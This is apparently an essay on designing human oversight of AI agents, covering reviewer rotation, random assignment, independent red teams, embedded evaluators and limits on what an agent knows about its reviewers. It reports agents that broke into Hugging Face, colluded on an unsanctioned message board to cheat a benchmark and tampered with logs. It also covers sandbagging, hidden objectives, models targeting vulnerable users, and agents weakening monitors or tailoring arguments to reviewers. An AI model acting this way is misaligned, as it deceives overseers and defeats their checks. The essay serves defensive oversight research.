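In each of 30 rounds, a participant in the role of a firm could offer up to nine units of play money to a participant in the role of a public official. If the official accepted, the official received three times the amount offered, and both players ran a 0.3% risk of losing everything they had earned. The official then chose between an honest option, which gave each of them 36 units, and one that gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but took three units from each of the 16 other people in the session. The instructions used neutral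 language and never mentioned bribery.

When the same two people played together in every round, firms offered an average of 2.93 units and officials chose the harmful option in 43.3% of rounds. When the computer changed the pairings each round, the average offer fell to 1.65 units and officials chose the harmful option in 14.3% of rounds. Firms offered less because they could not reward a helpful official in the next round. Officials who received an offer were also less likely to choose the harmful option in return.

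Abbink took the figures for fixed pairs from an earlier experiment with the same game, so he did not assign people at random to the two conditions. Few real offices could give a firm a new official for every decision, and the game left out the costs of rotation, such as training. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) reports a later experiment in which officials had committed to reciprocating bribes. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

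In AI oversight, the closest parallel to these experiments is a relationship between two people, such as a product manager who wants a release and a reviewer who would like an easy working relationship. The parallel is weaker for a reviewer and the agent under review. An agent might keep a reviewer content by producing work that is quick to approve, but the experiments tested nothing like that. Rotation also made the players strangers to each other, whereas an agent with records of past reviews may know every reviewer in the pool. The section after next discusses this problem.

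### Who chooses the auditor

Random assignment takes the choice of reviewer away from whoever wants the approval. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) included it in a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The state required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire a private audit firm, which measured their emissions in three seasons each year and reported the results to the regulator.

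The rules already included a form of rotation, since no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet 29% of audits under these rules falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. According to Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59% did. A plant paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than proper measurements would usually have cost, so some auditors probably did not take them.

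The experiment covered 473 plants. For each of about half of them, the researchers drew an auditor at random and paid that auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen, but not where or when. In the second year, the researchers also paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones.

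Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the change in rules mattered more than differences between auditors. The plants responded by polluting less.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, nobody knows how much random assignment contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on each other. Without random assignment, an auditor who wanted to be rehired would still have gained from a reputation for leniency, despite the back-checks. And random assignment would not have been enough if the fee had not covered the cost of the work.

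The old system also shows that false reporting can be widespread despite a limit on tenure when the people under review choose and pay the reviewer. If a product team can pick which colleague reviews its agent, and that colleague's time comes out of the team's budget, a six-month rotation rule will probably achieve little. A company could copy all the reforms by drawing reviewers at random, funding them centrally and having someone else re-examine a random sample of what they approve. It could also test reviewers by planting known flaws among the real proposals. The Gujarat auditors had a financial motive to report falsely, so the experiment is much less informative about an honest reviewer who misses flaws after reading too many good proposals.

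### Whether familiarity dulls honest reviewers

Factory inspections provide more direct evidence on familiarity. Short, Toffel and Hugill's *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. A large auditing company carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009 to check for violations such as child labour and blocked fire exits. Teams with at least one member who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of the average 6.5.

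Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory and accounted for later audits finding fewer problems. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, which makes bias less likely, though the assignment was not random. The effect of using a returning auditor is also small. Audits that the factory or its agent paid for reported 8% fewer violations than those the buyer paid for, so who paid seems to have mattered about twice as much as whether the auditor had visited before. More experienced auditors reported more violations, although each additional year of experience added less. A company therefore has reason to move its experienced reviewers to other systems, but not to replace them with beginners.

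Financial auditors have argued about rotation for decades. In the United States, the partner who leads a listed company's audit must step down after five years and wait another five before returning. Supporters expect a new partner to re-examine old judgements, but opponents expect the newcomer to miss errors while learning the business.

Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, studied 3,333 companies audited by six large US firms between 2008 and 2014, with 3,852 changes of audit partner. On average, they found no decline in audit quality over a partner's five-year term, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it. Companies did announce more corrections to their past accounts in the two years after a change, perhaps because some new partners found old mistakes. Audit firms also spent more hours on audits in the first year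 after a change, which may have prevented a dip in quality.

This is limited evidence against rotation because every partner in the data worked under the five-year limit. Gipper and colleagues suggest that the limit may be short enough to prevent a major decline, and the data don't cover what would happen if partners stayed for fifteen years.

The results from China are more favourable. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors made companies adjust their accounts more often in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. According to CUHK Business School, the data covered 6,341 company-years between 2006 and 2010, and Zhang explained the last-year adjustments by the departing partner's wish to tidy up before a colleague sees the work. If this explanation is right, reviewers work harder when they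 know that somebody will soon inherit their decisions, an advantage of scheduled rotation that its critics overlook.

*A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) covers 128 studies of changing audit partners or whole audit firms. Favourable and unfavourable results were roughly balanced until 2015, and favourable ones have been slightly more common since. The results depend on the country's rules, the type of rotation and the research method, so the evidence does not settle the argument. Florio also reports that the European Union required changes of audit firm as well as partner out of concern that a new partner may be reluctant to criticise a colleague's earlier work. The same could happen when one employee takes over the review of an AI agent from another.

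These studies all examined officials, accountants and inspectors. None tested rotation among people who review AI systems, and it is unclear whether any AI developer or evaluator has published or tested a rotation rule. The claim that rotation would help AI reviewers is therefore a fairly long inference. That inference seems safest where the problem is a relationship between people, and most doubtful where the problem is a flaw that is hard to see.

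### What a new reviewer does not know

A reviewer who has worked on the monitor for a year knows which alerts matter and which odd-looking lines of code are there for good reason. A newcomer may approve a dangerous change or block a safe one while learning this. Knowledge also gets lost in the handover. If the outgoing engineer allowed a temporary exception for a test server but never wrote down the plan to remove it in June, the successor may assume that the exception is permanent.

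An example with invented figures shows how a company might choose the length of a reviewer's term. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of harmful proposals in the first month on a system and 10% in the second, after which growing trust adds half a percentage point every month. The average miss rate is 20% if reviewers change every month and 15.7% if they change every two years. It is lowest, at 12.5%, with terms of six or seven months, but any term from three months to a year comes within about a percentage point of that. With figures like these, a company should avoid very short or very long terms, but the exact length makes little difference.

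Frequent rotation also makes slow drift harder to notice. Suppose the agent proposes ten changes to the monitor over a year, and each one reduces alerts by 3%. Each change looks like a sensible way to cut false alarms, but together they remove 26% of the alerts. If the company picks one of ten reviewers at random for each change, each reviewer will see one change on average. A permanent reviewer would see all ten, but might get used to the slow decline. The earlier test on a fixed set of dangerous commands would reveal the drift if the company compared each new version with the one from the start of the year, not just the previous one.

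Rare expertise is a harder problem for random assignment. If only two of the ten reviewers can recognise a certain kind of memory error, one randomly chosen reviewer will miss it 80% of the time, and a random pair will miss it 62% of the time. The permanent specialist whom random assignment replaced would have caught it every time.

### Overlapping terms and a reviewer who stays

Most of these costs are lower if the reviewers do not all change at once. *The Effects of Staggered and Simultaneous Audit Partner Rotations on Audit Quality* (2025) compares replacing partners at different times with replacing them together, in a setting where two partners sign each audit opinion. Audits were consistently better after staggered changes than after simultaneous ones, mainly in the first year. Compared with audits in which neither partner changed, audits were clearly worse after simultaneous changes,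 but there was only partial evidence that they were better after staggered ones. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, the published version of their study, Gipper and colleagues similarly report that the transition seems more disruptive when several members of an audit team are new to the client.

A company with two reviewers on each system could therefore give both a one-year term and replace one every six months. Or it could keep one reviewer permanently, to remember past decisions and notice drift, and draw the other at random for each proposal. The permanent reviewer may grow too trusting, and the agent may learn that person's habits, so the randomly drawn reviewer must be able to block a proposal alone. Both should still record their verdicts without seeing each other's, or the newcomer may defer to the colleague who knows the system.

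Audit firms also prepare for a change by having the next partner shadow the current one. Gipper and colleagues found signs of this in the hours that partners worked. Shadowing passes on knowledge, but it can also pass on trust and bad habits. A handover file should therefore contain facts, such as past objections, temporary exceptions and unanswered questions, and leave out the previous reviewer's opinion of how reliable the agent is. The new reviewer could also judge a few old proposals before reading the predecessor's decisions.

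Very short terms may weaken a reviewer's incentive to learn about the agent under review. In Italy, audit firms must leave a client after nine years and individual partners after seven, so a firm's second partner may have only two years with the client. *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* (2026) starts from the prediction that such a partner will put less effort into getting to know the client, because there is less time to benefit from it. A reviewer who expects to see an agent's work only once has even less reason to study how the agent behaves.

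For rare skills, the company can draw separately from the specialists and from everybody else. In the example with ten reviewers, every proposal would then go to at least one of the two people who recognise the memory error. But with only two specialists, an agent could guess which one was assigned half the time, and each would review about half the proposals. A company with a single specialist cannot rotate that job unless it trains a second person or borrows one from outside.

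## Separating red teams and outside evaluators from developers

A specialist from outside the company adds independence as well as another opinion. The three people who approved the change to the monitor all worked for the company that wanted it, and blind review and rotation would not have changed that. A separated red team, whose members try to break the agent or the monitor, answers to someone other than that company.

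Separation involves five jobs: building the system, attacking it, judging the findings, paying for the test, and controlling the test's tools and data. Separating only the attackers from the developers may achieve little. In an invented example, a red team finds 90% of serious flaws, but the developers decide which findings count and wrongly dismiss a third of them, so 40% of the flaws remain. If the red team found only 75% but an impartial judge wrongly dismissed just 5% of its findings, about 29% would remain.

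### Three kinds of independence

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software and other systems, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Ghanem notes that under the standard, a check counts as fully independent only if the organisation doing it has all three. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter from a 1993 review of the Space Shuttle's software, defines each kind. The table applies these definitions to the monitor.

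| Job | Kind of independence | What it would mean for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking the system | Technical | The attackers did not build the monitor or the agent, and they work out for themselves how it could fail |
| Controlling tools and data | Technical | The attackers use their own test tools, or run extra tests on any they share with the developers |
| Judging the findings | Managerial | The attackers choose what to test and which problems to pursue, and they report to the developers and senior managers at the same time |
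| Paying | Financial | The product team cannot cut or divert the attackers' budget |

An organisation can be managerially independent without being financially independent. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme, but the programme provided part of its funding. NASA's *SWE-141*, a handbook entry on independent software checks, is stricter. It excludes any checker that belongs to a company associated with the developer, and rules out even the appearance of a conflict of interest.

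In March 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The attacker found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. We can't tell from one exercise whether this was due to the attacker's independence, skill or simply three more weeks of work.

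### Two teams, one model

Ghanem objects that the standard addresses organisations, but shared errors can also come from tools. Two firms with separate staff, managers and budgets satisfy all three requirements even if they license the same AI model to search for flaws. Both then tend to miss the flaws that the model misses.

Suppose a company's red team and an outside evaluator each miss 10% of flaws. If their misses are independent, 1% of flaws get past both. But suppose both teams use the same model, and 8% of all flaws are ones that the model fails to flag and neither team looks for by hand. Then about 8% of flaws get past both, and the evaluator catches only about a fifth of what the red team missed.

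Using a different vendor's model may not help much, and may help less over time. Ghanem cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Panickssery and colleagues found that models acting as judges favour text they wrote themselves, which is a reason not to let a model grade its own work.

A shared specification can lead two teams to miss the same problem, as a shared model can. If the company's list of commands that the monitor must detect leaves out a dangerous one, both teams can test everything on the list without noticing the omission. At least one team should work out what the monitor is for before reading the list.

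### When a model helps to test itself

Sometimes the shared tool is the model under test. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its account of the model's safety findings at release in February 2026, that staff had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend) could influence the systems that measure it. It also warned that staff in a hurry may accept code they don't fully understand. It did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6.

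That judgement may well be right, but it presumably rests partly on evaluations that ran on that infrastructure. The evaluations could also go wrong without the model having bad goals. A scoring script might count a crashed test as a safe result, and the mistake could go unnoticed if the model that wrote the script also analysed the results.

The National Academies' rule for shared tools is that checkers should test the tools, so that a fault in a tool does not hide a fault in the product. This rule applies well to AI evaluation. A developer could run its evaluations on models whose correct scores staff already know, and have people rescore a random sample of results by hand. It could also freeze the evaluation code before the new model has access to it. The developer could do all of this without an outside organisation, although an outside evaluator would have more reason to insist on it.

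### Auditing games

If a red team finds nothing wrong with a real model, nobody knows whether the model is sound or the team missed something. Auditing games remove that uncertainty because one team gives a model a hidden property and a second team, not told what the property is, tries to find it. This is similar to planting known faults among real items to measure how well reviewers catch them.

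In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring system in its training would reward, even when users would not want that. Four teams then had up to three days to investigate the model. Three teams had access to its training data and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and all three uncovered the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and did not uncover it.

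Only one team had restricted access, so its failure may be due to skill or luck. The result is still a warning, because outside evaluators have often had about as much access as that fourth team, and an evaluator who is fully independent of the developer's organisation can still lack the evidence needed to find the problem.

Better access does not guarantee success either. AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test. A red team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team examined the models' internal workings, among other methods, but could not reliably identify the ones that were sandbagging. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct example of the task brought out its full performance. But the same training sometimes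 improved the normal models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

That uncertainty may be tolerable in a decision about whether to release a model. A company that wants to know the most a model can do could give every model the extra training and use the higher score, without determining which ones were sandbagging.

In both games, the investigators knew there was probably something to find. A team testing its hundredth ordinary model has less reason to keep looking. The red teams also planted the hidden properties, and a problem that arises by accident in training could be easier or harder to detect.

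### An outside review of a safety case

Outsiders can also examine a developer's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. The company argued that a model would need both top human-level stealth and situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances) to cause severe harm by scheming. Its tests suggested that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities.

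*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six outside reviewers that took about four person-months. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and noted concerns. Two later checked its logic step by step, taking one branch each and then criticising each other's work. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

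The reviewers found that nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness depended on the same ability to notice that a task was impossible without changing a configuration file. They counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model that passed or failed one of the nine for an irrelevant reason could easily do the same on the other eight.

They also objected that Google DeepMind had relied on human oversight without justification. The company had argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, so an AI under comparable oversight would need to be exceptionally stealthy to do the same. But the safety case did not specify who would review the model's work, who could stop it or how quickly. Barrett and colleagues add that AI systems work faster than employees and can produce more than people can realistically review, and that many copies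 of one model may all make the same mistake. In Google DeepMind's tests, models swayed human decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. If AI helps to write the monitors and logging systems, the oversight also depends partly on the AI it is meant to oversee.

Their historical examples are less convincing. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Both cases show that one accepted change can do great damage without stealth, and the altered monitor could do the same. But both were accidents, whereas the safety case concerned covert pursuit of a goal. Knight Capital's loss is also below $1 billion, the financial threshold the reviewers chose for severe harm after finding that the safety case did not define the term.

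The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini or meant it only as research, and they applied the stricter standard for deployment. Outsiders who have little but published material can show that an argument has a gap, but they cannot know whether the company has evidence that would fill it. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal material, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

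### Assigned critics and real sceptics

Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe, and they recommend doing so to counter the confirmation bias of people who write safety cases. A company could give an employee the same role. Psychologists have studied such devil's advocates for decades, mostly in groups discussing a plan or a problem.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments on business decisions found that people decided better when an assigned devil's advocate criticised a plan than when they only received an expert's recommendation. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared people who really held a minority view with people assigned to argue for it, and tried several versions of the assigned role. Real dissent led others to produce more and better ideas than any of those versions did. In related work, they found signs that role-played dissent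 prompted people to think up more arguments for what they already believed.

These results are consistent, because Schwenk compared an assigned critic with no critic and Nemeth compared an assigned critic with a sincere one. A company should therefore keep its assigned red team, but try to include people who really doubt that the system is safe. Blind review could help identify them, since an engineer who privately objected to a release before knowing what anyone else thought is a better candidate than one who approved it.

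The experiments measured ideas and decisions, not flaws found in software. A red team also has an advantage over someone who only argues, because it can demonstrate a working attack. Developers may dismiss an argument they think is play-acting, but will find it harder to dismiss a dangerous command that the monitor has just failed to report. Sincerity probably matters most at the start, when people decide what to attack and when to give up.

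### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cyber-security benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outsiders investigate. The resulting report, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), lists two staff members from the non-profit METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, also a non-profit, who worked at OpenAI for six days in total.

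In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents running in separate sandboxes (isolated environments) used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had developed a general way to cheat on the benchmark. They then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept their cheats. They also tried to tamper with logs, which are a separate source of information only if agents cannot edit them.

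The investigators had some independence. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, and the report states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. But OpenAI controlled how long they could stay. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days at first and later returned twice by invitation.

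There was also too much material for three people to read. According to Mother Jones, the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators disclosed this, but their conclusions still depended partly on tools that may share blind spots with the agents they were investigating. With more days on site, they could have checked more of the records by hand.

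METR had called for independent inquiries soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log such incidents systematically and look for the causes of the worst ones in how the models were trained and used. Under the proposal, independent researchers would ideally carry out these investigations or at least review them.

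### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access like that of employees. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same. These "embedded" evaluators work inside the AI company but belong to another organisation. The National Academies' chapter uses "embedded" differently, to describe the weakest of four arrangements, in which the checkers belong to the developer and report to the same managers as the people they check.

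Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would probably fail NASA's rule as well.

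The arrangement with METR, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, is much closer to what IEEE 1012 describes. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, six METR employees have desks at Anthropic and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. They cannot see a few categories of information, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and, in most cases, model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that it considers the redactions excessive.

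METR has the highest of three levels of access to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, explains that evaluators at the lowest level conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish, while those at the middle level don't need permission. If a company can block unfavourable reports, outsiders learn less from the favourable ones, so the evaluator's level of access matters when a company cites an "independent" evaluation.

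Anthropic's stated criteria exclude evaluators that own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's fee raises doubt about whether it meets these criteria. METR takes no fee, but it acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and others have supplied access and tokens, the units in which companies measure the use of their models. If METR used Claude to analyse Claude's records, it would share a tool with Anthropic even though its staff, managers and money were separate. The criteria should make clear whether this counts as operational dependence.

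OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced pilots with four organisations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people to OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work.

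The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), quotes more of the terms:

- Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.
- METR can set its own priorities, within agreed limits, but its first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
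- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire works mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to, and none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of the evaluator's team. The National Academies' definition of managerial independence requires checkers to choose for themselves what to examine and how, and OpenAI has granted only part of that independence.

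Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, an evaluator with a desk, a laptop and a list of approved contacts could still not hear about the problem that worries staff most.

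### What the law will require

All of these arrangements are voluntary. So is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, in which six technology companies agreed to outside audits. OpenAI said in its announcement that the pilots also support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Illinois has gone further. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July. From 1 January 2028, the law will require developers of the most advanced AI with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent third-party compliance audits and publish summaries. A compliance audit normally checks whether a company has met its obligations, which is a narrower question than whether its model is safe. The developer will presumably also choose and pay the auditor,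 an arrangement that the Gujarat experiment replaced with random assignment and central funding.

Like the EU's rule on biometric matches, the law will leave practical questions open, in this case about tools and data. AVERI, an auditing organisation that began work in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has tried one way to protect test data. In its pilot with Google, according to MINT Research, the company cannot see the evaluator's test prompts. Google therefore can't train a model on them, even by accident. To address the question about tools, auditors could disclose which AI models they used and which results they checked by hand. Their ownership and fees would not reveal that they had used a model to help test itself.

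## Limiting what the AI knows about its reviewers

Outside evaluators, blind verdicts and random assignment all help reviewers judge independently. An agent that knows who will review its work can undo part of this by tailoring its argument to each reviewer. Suppose it wants to change a monitor. It could tell the engineer that the change passes every test, the security specialist that the rules on stolen passwords stay the same, and the manager that false alarms take up two days of the team's time each month. All three statements may be true, and all three reviewers could approve for different reasons without ever seeing each other's verdicts.

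A hypothetical example shows how this makes the reviewers' misses coincide. Suppose each of three reviewers normally misses 10% of harmful changes, but misses 60% when the agent tailors its argument to that reviewer. If the agent does this for all three reviewers on one harmful change in ten, each reviewer's overall miss rate rises to 15%. If their misses were independent, 0.34% of harmful changes would get past all three. Instead, 2.25% do, nearly seven times as many, because the agent raises all three miss rates on the same changes.

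Now suppose the agent doesn't know who the three reviewers are and has room for only one argument, which suits one of them. A harmful change then gets past all three 0.6% of the time (60% × 10% × 10%), compared with 21.6% when each reviewer gets a suitable argument. But if the agent can fit all three arguments into one summary, and each reviewer responds to the one that suits them, the figure returns to 21.6% even with the reviewers anonymous. Hiding reviewers' identities therefore helps much more if the company also limits how much the agent can write.

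### Names, past decisions and traits

An agent may have three kinds of information about a reviewer. The simplest is the reviewer's name and role. With the name, the agent can look up what the reviewer has published. The role is often more useful to the agent, because it suggests what the reviewer will check and what they will leave to others.

Past decisions show what a reviewer tends to let through. An agent might learn from the security specialist's last fifty verdicts that she rarely opens files that a proposal does not touch, which is why the harmful change to the monitor would get past her.

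An agent can also infer a reviewer's expertise, impatience or half-formed opinion from how the reviewer writes. If the engineer asks, "This only removes duplicate alerts, right?", the agent learns which answer he hopes to hear. A company can easily delete reviewers' names from a form, but that doesn't hide what their questions reveal about them.

### Whether personal data makes an AI more persuasive

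The main experiments on tailored persuasion involved political opinions and investments, and their results conflict. In Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), 900 people debated social and political questions with another person or with GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, participants had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than those who debated a human without it (plausible range 26% to 161%). When GPT-4 lacked the information, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that chance could explain.

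Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal data than without it. They withdrew this claim in an *Author Correction* (September 2026) after finding a calculation error. The odds of persuasion were 48.7% higher with the data, but the plausible range runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher, so the experiment is compatible with both a large benefit from personal data and no benefit.

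*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample of 76,977 UK adults. Each person talked to one of 19 AI models, which tried to change their mind on one of 707 political issues. The researchers tested three ways of using personal data: adding the person's opinion and reasons to the model's instructions, training the model on personalised conversations, and having a second model use personal data to choose the most persuasive reply. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (plausible range 0.22 to 0.64) to an average shift in opinion of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

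Information mattered more than personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models told to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the persuasion strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points, so the effect of personal data was about the same size as the shift associated with one or two more claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

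A more recent experiment found a larger effect. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people with investing experience to rank three similarly attractive stocks, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it connected its arguments to personal details such as their job, income, household and values. For another half, chosen separately, it matched its style to their personality.

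Tying the arguments to people's circumstances raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% (odds ratio 2.76, plausible range 1.62 to 4.68). It also roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, 1.23 to 3.38). Matching people's style had no clear effect. Participants who received tailored arguments noticed the tailoring and said the AI had influenced them more, but they trusted it about as much as the other participants did. Noticing the tailoring evidently did not protect them, so a company should not expect warning reviewers to help much.

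The tailored arguments changed how people ranked the stocks but had no detectable effect on how likely they said they were to invest in each one. Rahman and colleagues gave the AI every participant's first ranking and reasons, even in the conditions without tailoring. The experiment therefore measured how much personal details add when the AI already has a person's views on the stocks.

Differences between the tasks may explain some of the conflict. A person's income and household are relevant to which stock suits them, but less so to many political questions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) suggests that studies also disagree partly because they define personalisation differently. In its experiments with 10,101 people, the effects of AI manipulation differed between public policy, finance and health. Results from any of these areas may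 therefore be a poor guide to code review.

A reviewer's household should have no bearing on whether a monitor works. The engineer's question has a right answer, which he can find by running the monitor. The manager's choice is more like ranking the stocks, because reasonable people can disagree about how much coverage to give up for fewer false alarms. Tailored arguments are therefore probably more dangerous when reviewers weigh risks against benefits than when they check facts.

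The size of personalisation's effect matters because it compounds across reviewers. Personalisation increased persuasion by about 5% in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. If it raised each reviewer's miss rate by the same proportion, the number of harmful changes that three otherwise independent reviewers all miss would rise by 16%. If it raised miss rates as much as it raised the share of people who changed their stock ranking, that number would be nearly five times as high. Neither experiment measured missed harms, so these figures show only how strongly the number of missed harms depends on the size of the effect.

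### When training rewards approval

An AI can learn to tailor its behaviour even if nobody asks it to persuade anyone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model now well out of date, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapy chatbot for users who felt drawn to things like drug use or theft.

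Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. In the main version, the background information described the vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when it did not call them gullible.

Ordinary testing would probably have missed this. On standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the model that had targeted 2% of users scored about the same as before training. A reviewer reading 50 random conversations would have had a 36% chance of seeing none that involved a vulnerable user.

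All the users were simulated, and they differed more obviously than colleagues in a review team would. But a company would create similar conditions if it trained an agent on reviewers' approvals and showed it who gave each one, because the agent could then tell the reviewers apart by name.

Williams and colleagues argue that paid raters are harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. The model can then learn only tricks that work on average across all raters. This is a good argument for anonymity, but anonymity, like random assignment, doesn't protect against weaknesses that all reviewers share.

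### Memory makes models more agreeable

Many AI systems keep notes on earlier conversations, which can have a similar effect without further training. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) found that models given two weeks of conversations from each of 38 people tended to agree with those people too readily. Short user profiles were associated with the largest increases in agreement, such as 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models reflected a person's viewpoint more closely only when they could infer it accurately from the conversations.

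*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared models that used one of three memory systems with models that received the earlier conversations. The memory systems increased sycophancy more, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes from the conversation. A note such as "the specialist accepts a change if the old tests pass" may help an AI tailor its work to the reviewer more than a long transcript would, where that fact is easy to overlook.

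Deleting the notes solves only part of the problem. In *PersistBench* (2026), a test of long-term memory in AI models, switching off memory substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models tested, but they still failed about 30% of the time on average. The true figure may be lower, because the AI that graded the answers could see the user's stored beliefs and may have counted accidental agreement as sycophancy.

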